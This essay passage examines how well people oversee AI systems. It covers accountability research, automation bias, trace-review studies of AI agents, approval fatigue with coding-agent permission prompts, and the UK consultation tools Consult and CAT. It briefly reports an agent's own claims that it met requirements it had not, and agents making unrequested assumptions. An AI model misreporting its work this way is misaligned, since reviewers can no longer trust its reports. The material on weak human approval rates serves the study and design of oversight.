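Rivelli considers the objection that the committee would approve whatever the AI system suggested, which would pass off the machine's choice as a human one. The paper replies that the committee has to compare several options instead of accepting or refusing one, that explicit steps are easier to criticise than persuasive prose, and that the committee has to argue for its choice without appealing to the model's opinion. These defences are plausible, but Rivelli presents the method as a philosophical account of legitimacy and doesn't test it. Three rules from one model could also cover a narrower range of options than they appear to. If none of them lets an official use discretion, the committee may never discuss discretion,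 although it can ask the experts for more options.

There is better evidence for having people judge first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 participants on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see an AI system's recommendation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. Users also rated them least favourably, a trade-off that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* still treats as central in October 2026.

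A randomised experiment with trainee teachers supports the same conclusion. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* used classroom scenarios and compared participants' final choice of plan and rationale with the AI recommendation. Those who made their own judgment first were less susceptible to misleading advice. The paper notes that someone who rejects bad advice may still make a different mistake, so less agreement with bad advice doesn't always mean a better answer.

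In both experiments, people chose among given answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* points out that researchers have paid less attention to overreliance in AI-assisted writing, where people want to work without interruption. An official who drafts reasons with an AI system is both choosing and writing. Judging first also takes up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

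### Whether people take more care when they expect to explain

Requiring people to give reasons might be worthwhile even if nobody reads them, as long as it makes people more careful. Psychologists began testing whether it does before language models existed, partly with flight simulators.

Skitka, in *Automation*, reports how large the problem was without any such duty. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told those with the aid that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also recommended the wrong action six times. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and about 23% followed all six. Students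 with the aid still handled more events correctly overall (88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7) because the aid was usually right.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They used a similar simulated task and varied what students would have to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. An official who answers to a manager for speed has no comparable reason to check the draft.

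Results with professional pilots are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable and not others, the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. Only a later analysis found a pattern, among pilots who said they felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. Perhaps feeling accountable made them check, or perhaps conscientious pilots both check more and feel more accountable. A housing office can't be sure that imposing a duty by memo will make staff feel accountable.

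In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under rather narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, care more about how people reached the decision than about the result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

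A 1989 experiment helps explain why the conditions matter. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* found that people who knew the audience's views shifted towards them, while people who didn't thought more flexibly and self-critically. Those who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

By these standards, a box marked "reasons" under a finished draft is badly placed. Officials have already seen an answer and may have settled on it, so the box encourages them to defend it. If they know that their manager likes refusals, it also encourages them to conform. It would be better to tell officials, before they open a file, that a reviewer from outside the team may ask how they reached their decision. This suggestion follows from the research but would need its own test.

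Having to write a justification can make the same people both more accurate and more likely to conform. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, had 247 students rate the performance of workers in a videotaped simulation. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately, but accountable students also moved towards an answer the experimenters had hinted at. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information their own constituency would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

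Expecting an interview can also redirect effort without improving the overall result. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people share resources with an automated partner in a computer simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. Those expecting the interview shared more and scored lower, while their partners scored higher, but the combined score did not differ significantly between the groups. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the accountable participants took longer to decide.

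*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither accountability for the process nor for the outcome significantly improved people's moral judgements. The paper cites earlier meta-analyses in which the effects of accountability varied with the audience, setting and task complexity.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate how careless people are when they have no duty to explain their decisions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. All four studies with no such evidence used experts doing work that suited their field. Officials who already care about their cases may therefore benefit less from a new duty to explain. However, the experts' knowledge,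 and not just their motivation, could also explain the difference.

None of these accountability experiments used a language model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (October 2026) proposes that teachers who expect to explain their use of generative AI will verify more, but that the effect will be weaker, or turn defensive, if they regard the audience as symbolic or punitive. That fits the older research, but language models add a difficulty. Students in the flight simulators had to prepare their own explanations, whereas an official can ask the AI system for one.

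### What a full record does to candour

Even if a duty to explain makes people more careful, a complete record can make them less frank. In a case conference, an official might say "I think this rule is unfair, and I nearly ignored it". If the conference is recorded, the same official may say only that the rule applies, leaving these doubts out of both the discussion and the tribunal's record.

The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how publishing records affects deliberation. Members of its interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve then began publishing transcripts five years after each meeting. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but they found signs of better preparation too, and their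 measure of influence suggested that the benefit outweighed the harm. Central bankers have staff to help them prepare and reputations to protect, so the benefit might not outweigh the harm in a housing office.

Written reasons can also become a way to look rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this risk for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Critics of judging analysts by their process warn that it can become a ritual, and that analysts may spend effort convincing superiors of their rigour when they should be studying the outside world. A language model makes it much easier to write reasons for show.

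Judging people by results avoids some of this, and Tetlock and Mellers point out that it can protect dissenters who turn out to be right. But people manipulate results as well. When managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. If the office judged officials by how many refusals a tribunal overturned, some might approve any applicant who seemed likely to appeal. Results are also of little use when people don't agree on what the right decision is.

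An office can reduce the cost to candour by recording less. It could keep the options, the reasons and the fact of a disagreement, but leave out who said what, which is the opposite of Rivelli's rule that the record should attribute dissent to named people. Anonymous dissent is easier to voice, but a tribunal can't question an anonymous dissenter. The office could also delay access, as the Federal Reserve does, though an applicant who is about to lose a flat can't wait five years. (The law in some countries shields part of an office's internal discussion for similar reasons.)

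Conversations with an AI system raise the same problem in a more private setting. An official may want to ask a basic question that would be embarrassing in front of colleagues, such as whether sick pay counts as income. If the office keeps every message, the official may not ask, or may ask on a personal phone, where the office has no record and no control over the applicant's data. Letting officials discard exploratory messages would free them to ask, but it has the same weakness as letting scientists choose which AI conversations to disclose.

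## What reviewers catch when the steps are visible

Even if the housing office shows its officials everything an auditor could want: the summary, the criteria with page numbers, the AI system's steps and its draft reasons, an official might still miss that the summary leaves out the doctor's letter. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without one's usual checks. Many of the students in Skitka's flight simulator showed this bias even though they had reliable instruments in front of them.

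Several experiments in 2026 tested whether people catch more of an AI agent's errors when they can see its trace, the step-by-step record of its actions and comments. Better displays helped people navigate a trace. The evidence that these displays help people notice a wrong result is weaker and varies with the kind of error.

### Errors missed with an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions, next to screenshots of the pages it visited.

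In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Person and agent together got the wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

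Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Some saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One, for example, noticed that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The agent also made choices nobody had asked it to make. For example, it assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this assumption, one only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

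### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three condensed displays by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, saw a finished answer with one of the displays and decided whether the answer was correct. The full trace was always available.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
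|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it, and some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the steps that produced them. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The comparison is rough because each display had its own three tasks, and some may have been harder than others.

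When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible person would also open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. But the flowchart shows only the sequence of steps, so it looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up. Participants also compared the steps with what they would have done themselves, so a familiar plan reassured them about work they had not checked.

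Evidence could mislead them in a similar way. The screenshots came from pages the agent had chosen, and participants who saw a source for every claim tended to stop checking. One pointed out that they could check only the steps the agent had taken, not the sources it had never opened. In the housing office, a flowchart reading "extract income, compare with limit, draft refusal" would look sensible even with the doctor's letter missing.

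### The final interface

The researchers then built an interface around the specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

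The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. The calculation divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, and then shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / S × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages, S is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in each. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary trace. The combined standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, and there were 13 such judgements with each interface. That gives −41.2 / 61.7 × 0.97, or −0.65, and the minus sign means that the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium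 one and 0.8 a large one. (Comparisons across all answers use a variant for paired data.)

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
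| Confidence, when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed when using the new interface.

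With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. They said they wouldn't do that in everyday work.

The green ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. An official who sees "medical evidence considered ✓" has less reason to open the doctor's letter than one who sees no tick.

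### Studies with better results

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished task into a graph of connected steps. The user can open any step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks with a chat window and the results, and in some sessions they also had the graph. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

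The benefit varied with the error:

| Error | Caught with chat only | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a real one in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

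The graph was most helpful for errors that changed its shape. One participant saw two branches writing to two sheets and realised that there should have been a third. The fictional place didn't change the graph, because the agent had performed the right step but got the content wrong. A refusal based on a misread doctor's letter would be the same kind of error, but if the system never opened the letter, the graph might show a gap.

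People were also right more often when they compared sources, such as the instructions with the output. They were right in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, in one of ten when they looked only at the final output, and in neither of the two when they looked only at the graph. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so this doesn't prove that telling everyone to do it would work as well.

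Every task that participants reviewed in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. This gap matters for an office because an official who distrusts every draft also catches every error but saves no time. In the Microsoft study, half the answers were right, so rejecting everything would have earned only half marks.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real coding session. They were right 95% of the time with the diagram and 76% with the ordinary text log. They took 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the log.

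The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Anyone asked where an error is already knows that there is one. An official reviewing a draft refusal gets no such hint. The software shows a red mark only when it registers a failure, and skipping the doctor's letter would not register as one.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people look up facts in long traces, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With the new display, they answered 38% faster and got 93% of the answers right, compared with 80% without it. They knew from the quiz where to look, so the result is useful evidence for an auditor who has a specific question, but noticing that something is wrong is a different task.

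In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants with the graph recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and did better on questions about the process. But four of the six who had the graph for the customer reviews still missed the duplicates. A person could recall that the agent read the old reviews, classified the new ones and updated the sheet, and still not notice that it never used the old ones.

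In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, PISTA, which stops after each significant step, shows the formula it used, and lets the user correct that step before it continues. Sixteen people found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with an agent that delivered a finished spreadsheet. The software had pointed out some of these problems. The finished spreadsheets met about half the requirements with either agent.

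PISTA's users understood the work better and explained more fully what the agent had done and why. Most also felt more ownership of the result. But one said that because they trusted PISTA more, they didn't feel the need to check so thoroughly, which resembles the misplaced confidence in the Microsoft study.

| Study | People | What they had to do | Result with the ordinary view | Result with the new view |
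|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | Judge answers, half of them wrong | 13 of 24 errors caught | 13 of 24 errors caught |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | Judge finished tasks, all with an error | 7 of 23 errors caught | 15 of 23 errors caught |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 | Complete a spreadsheet with an agent | 1.75 problems found per session | 2.12 problems found per session |
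| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer questions about short excerpts | 76% correct | 95% correct |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts in long traces | 80% correct | 93% correct |

The studies in the top two rows are the most relevant to the housing office, because participants had to decide for themselves whether a finished result was acceptable. Their findings differ, possibly because of the kinds of errors involved. Two of the four errors in the graph study were visible in the structure of the work, while the Microsoft team chose questions that no single screenshot could answer. Participants in all five studies were also fresh, knew they were taking part in a test, and handled a few items each, whereas the official has sixty files a day.

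### Errors that give no warning

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write a series of six small functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and two contained an error that the check missed. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

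Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so an auditor would learn very little from a confidence rating on the approval form.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The average was 4.14 when they caught a silent error and 3.49 when they missed one. The ratings were useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, but didn't show who was more thorough than whom. Officials in an office would soon learn that 5 is the best answer, so the ratings might also lose their value there.

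Activity on the screen was a poor guide to careful work. People who caught a silent error spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The number of keystrokes and mouse movements didn't distinguish them from people who missed it. Those who caught the error also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8, but that includes time spent repairing the code. A manager who used the audit trail to reward busy reviewers could reward people who had missed errors.

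A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently only briefly. When a silent error came directly after a failed check, participants caught 12 of 24. When a correct solution came in between, they caught one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds, an official who has just caught a bad draft will check the next file closely and the one after it much less closely.

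Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They caught 10 of 36 silent errors before that and 18 of 35 afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

### Approval over time

Reviewers in an office see drafts from the same system for months, much longer than the hour or two an experiment lasts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public GitHub projects. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

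Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review and became shorter. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving.

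Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers had learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and sensibly trusted it more.
- Reviewers had too much to do and approved changes to clear the backlog. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.
- Reviewers had become habituated, meaning that after many uneventful reviews they approved without looking closely.

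They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. They argue that if people had merely become more trusting, they would have approved more but inspected as carefully as before. However, a comment usually records a problem that the reviewer found, so better code could produce the same pattern by giving reviewers fewer problems to comment on and more reason to approve.

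Other comparisons narrow the possible explanations but don't settle on one. The changes did not get smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely cause. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A statistical model linked the rise to the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all to the date. But each reviewer's total grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the makers of the agents also released improvements during the period.

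Yu and colleagues had no data on defects in the code, which they acknowledge is the crucial limitation. If the share of faulty changes fell by as much as approval rose, the reviewers did nothing wrong, but if it stayed the same, more faulty code got through. The housing office would face the same uncertainty if its officials corrected 20% of drafts in January and 8% in June.

### Anthropic's figures on approvals

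Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. New users let it run without any such approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

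Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and intervening at the right moment may be better supervision than approving every step. But the figures don't measure whether people intervene at the right moment. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People still using a program after 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

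In August 2026 the company reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate if 3% of the commands deserved refusal, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and people are more likely to have a preference about it.

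Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

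Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with that automatic check, so it had an interest in manual approval doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Even so, the true detection rate would have to be far above the measured 13.6% before anyone could rely on such approvals. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

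Other accounts support the idea that people tire of approving prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview and survey study, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The study warns against treating repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect fatigue or habit. Zhong and colleagues, who found that many prompts hide a command's effects, also report that some people turn prompts off because a session can involve hundreds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

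The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the automatic check is better than constant requests for confirmation, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An automatic check is enough for deleting a folder if it prevents the damage, but an applicant who is refused a rent grant by the housing office is entitled to have a person consider the decision, even if a program usually blocks bad refusals. The office could still use automatic checks for routine steps, so that officials have fewer approvals to give and more attention for the important ones.

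### Lessons for designing reviews

The evidence gives some support for showing reviewers the requirements and assumptions. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing the assumptions, and the specification did best in the comparison of displays, but the final interface didn't help them catch more errors. Ticks on the list that repeat what the AI system reports about itself are likely to reassure people without good reason. It would be safer for the office to derive the ticks from the log, so that the screen shows "pages 33 to 35 (doctor's letter): not opened", and to leave matters of judgement unticked. For the rent grant, an assumption might read "all of the March payment counts as March income", with a link to the payslip and the rule.

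The office could also ask the official to check one or two important figures against the file before approving, because comparing sources was the most successful habit in the graph study. The request should vary from case to case, or it will become another familiar prompt.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many drafts from the same system, and having a second person check a sample from anyone with a long run of approvals. Neither measure has been tested yet. Rotation could also let more errors through if less skilled reviewers take over. In the study of silent errors, advanced programmers caught 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. The office should therefore rotate experienced officials between kinds of work rather than give the drafts to the newest staff. If attention also falls within a session, as Anthropic's figures suggest, shorter sessions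 may help too.

The most useful step is probably to insert known errors, because approval rates, confidence and time on screen all leave open whether reviewers would notice a bad draft. In the housing office it could work like this:

1. A senior official takes closed cases with an undisputed outcome, changes the names, and introduces one realistic error into each draft, such as leaving out a medical letter or counting a loan as income.
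2. The software mixes these drafts with the day's real ones, along with some unaltered closed cases that show how often officials reject a good draft.
3. The component that sends letters has a list of the test cases and blocks them whatever the official decides.
4. The official learns the result soon afterwards, since feedback seems to improve detection.
5. The audit trail marks the test cases once they are over, so that nobody later mistakes them for real decisions.

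Suppose officials catch 24 of 40 planted errors in a quarter. The best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but with only 40 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. That is precise enough to reveal a detection rate like the one Anthropic found, but not to rank individual officials, who might have seen five test cases each. Ranking them would also give them a reason to hunt for the tests instead of reading the files.

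Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and each one takes time to review. Staff should know that the office plants errors, even if they don't know which cases are tests. The office can also estimate roughly how many bad letters go out by combining the share of planted errors that officials catch with an estimate of how often the system's drafts are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and officials catch 60% of them, 20 applicants receive a wrong decision. The office could then try a different screen or rota and see whether that number falls.

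## Saving effort in the analysis of public consultations

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and invites anyone interested to comment. The UK's central government runs around 500 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Analysing the responses to one consultation by hand can take months, and the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost at up to £100,000. The Incubator, a technical team inside government, has built an AI tool called Consult to do much of this analysis. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute have built another, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). The UK government's *innovation and prototyping* page reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and that all central departments should be able to use it from 2027.

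Public consultations are a good case for studying how much effort AI saves and how much human attention remains. Few other uses of AI in government have as many published measurements, and officials are legally expected to consider the responses.

### The duty to consider what people wrote

British public bodies don't always have to consult, but if they do, they must do it properly. The usual test comes from a 1985 case, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, about a council's plans to reorganise its schools. It has four parts, known as the Gunning principles:

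- The body must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal and respond intelligently.
- It must give them enough time.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Haringey had asked residents about a cut in council tax support without telling them about the alternatives it had rejected, and the court held the consultation unlawful. The court explained that the purposes of consulting include reaching better decisions and letting people take part in decisions that affect them.

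The fourth principle matters most here. It allows ministers to rely on their officials' summaries instead of reading every response, as long as the summaries contain what they need to know. When people did the analysis, somebody had read at least a good share of the responses. With an AI tool, a department can produce a summary of 50,000 responses without anyone reading them.

### How Consult and CAT work

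For each question, both tools first draw up a list of themes, such as "cost" or "training", and then label each response with the themes it mentions.

| Step | Consult | CAT | What people can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find themes | Software looks for common themes across all the responses | Several runs of a language model read the responses in different random orders, and a further step merges their lists | In CAT, users can trace a merged theme back to the original lists |
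| Approve themes | Officials review the list alongside example responses | Officials read a random sample of responses and compare it with the list | They can add, remove, merge, split or reword themes |
| Label responses | A language model assigns the approved themes | Several model runs vote on each theme, and the majority decides | Reviewers can correct labels, but CAT makes this check optional |
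| Report | A dashboard shows how often each theme appeared | Counts come with margins of error | Officials can read the original responses, choose quotations and write the report |

CAT also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. The model adds a comment explaining why it created or merged each theme. These comments have the same weaknesses as any explanation a model gives of its own reasoning, so the links back to the original lists are better evidence of where a theme came from.

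Approving the themes is the most important step for people to get right. A wrong label affects one response, but if a theme is missing from the list, the software can't count it in any response. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also favours spending people's time on the themes and accepting some error in the labels, but for different reasons. It treats the counts only as broad proportions and assumes that the responses are valuable mainly for their depth and context.

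### Measuring agreement with F1

Both teams compare the tool's labels with a person's using a measure called the F1 score. For one response, it is:

F1 = 2 × (labels in common) / (labels from the tool + labels from the person)

Suppose a consultation asks about cosmetic injections. For one response, the tool assigns the labels "hygiene" and "training", and the reviewer assigns "hygiene", "training" and "cost". They share two labels, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. For a second response, the tool assigns "hygiene" and "cost" and the reviewer assigns only "hygiene", so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. For a third, they assign the same labels, so F1 is 1, and the average across the three responses is 0.82.

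F1 combines precision (here, the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose) with recall (the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool also chose). The evaluations treat the reviewer's labels as correct, but swapping the two sets of labels would give the same score, so F1 measures agreement. If the tool and the reviewer misread a response in the same way, the F1 score for that response is still 1.

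### The Scottish trial

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided up the responses, saw Consult's labels for each one and corrected them where necessary. The average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers made no changes to 60% of responses. The median review took 23 seconds.

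At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 90 words in 23 seconds. Responses that took reviewers 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, so reviewers generally had time to read them, and they spent more time on longer ones. But each question had between 10 and 18 themes, and nobody can seriously consider 18 themes in the few seconds left after reading. Reviewers probably read the response and checked whether Consult's labels looked reasonable.

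The corrections changed the counts more than the rankings. On the question with the fewest themes, no theme moved more than one place, but one theme's count rose from 109 to 142. Across all six questions, themes moved about one place on average, though a few moved four or five. Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends mainly on the rankings. That is reasonable for common themes, but rankings help little in finding a good argument that only three people made.

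The tool was also poor at noticing when a response didn't fit the list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult only 47 times. Consult used "No reason given" 1,086 times and reviewers 723 times, so they must have removed at least a third of those labels. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". In some of these, the software had apparently recorded that a person gave no reason when the person had given one that wasn't on the list. (Reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity, and sometimes by mistake.)

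Approving the themes took far more effort than expected. Officials found each round as hard as the last, and worried that the list had to be perfect because they couldn't change it afterwards. They first saw three example responses per theme, and asked for more. When they later reviewed responses marked "Other", they often found that Consult's original long list had covered the point, and concluded that they should have changed the AI's themes less. An auditor would need the long list to discover this, which is a good reason to keep it with the final list.

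### The work and pensions evaluation

A much larger test used a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to the consultation's 17 questions. Two people reviewed each response separately in the first phase, and one person did in the second.

| | Responses | Identical labels | Average F1 |
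|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers compared with each other | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult compared with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers all started from Consult's labels, and this alone could produce the result.

Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's labels on a random 20% of responses, without reading any of them. Each reviewer matches Consult on 80% of responses. Both leave the label unchanged on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so that is how often they match each other, unless they happen to make the same changes. Consult would appear more reliable than the reviewers regardless of how good its labels were.

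Consult's labels may still have been good, since reviewers do read the responses and they kept the labels most of the time. But a fair comparison would need people to label responses without seeing Consult's labels. The two phases are also hard to compare because they covered different responses, and policy experts commented on the themes in between.

Responses from a campaign website show how much the score can depend on the circumstances. When two people reviewed each of these responses, Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. When one person reviewed each response in the next phase, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluation does not explain the increase. The themes may have improved, or the later reviewers may have made fewer corrections.

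The median review took 19 seconds. At that speed, the 104,738 individual reviews would have taken about 550 hours, and probably more because long responses pull the average above the median. These reviews were meant to help the department decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses. A department that had to repeat them for every consultation would save much less effort.

### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses

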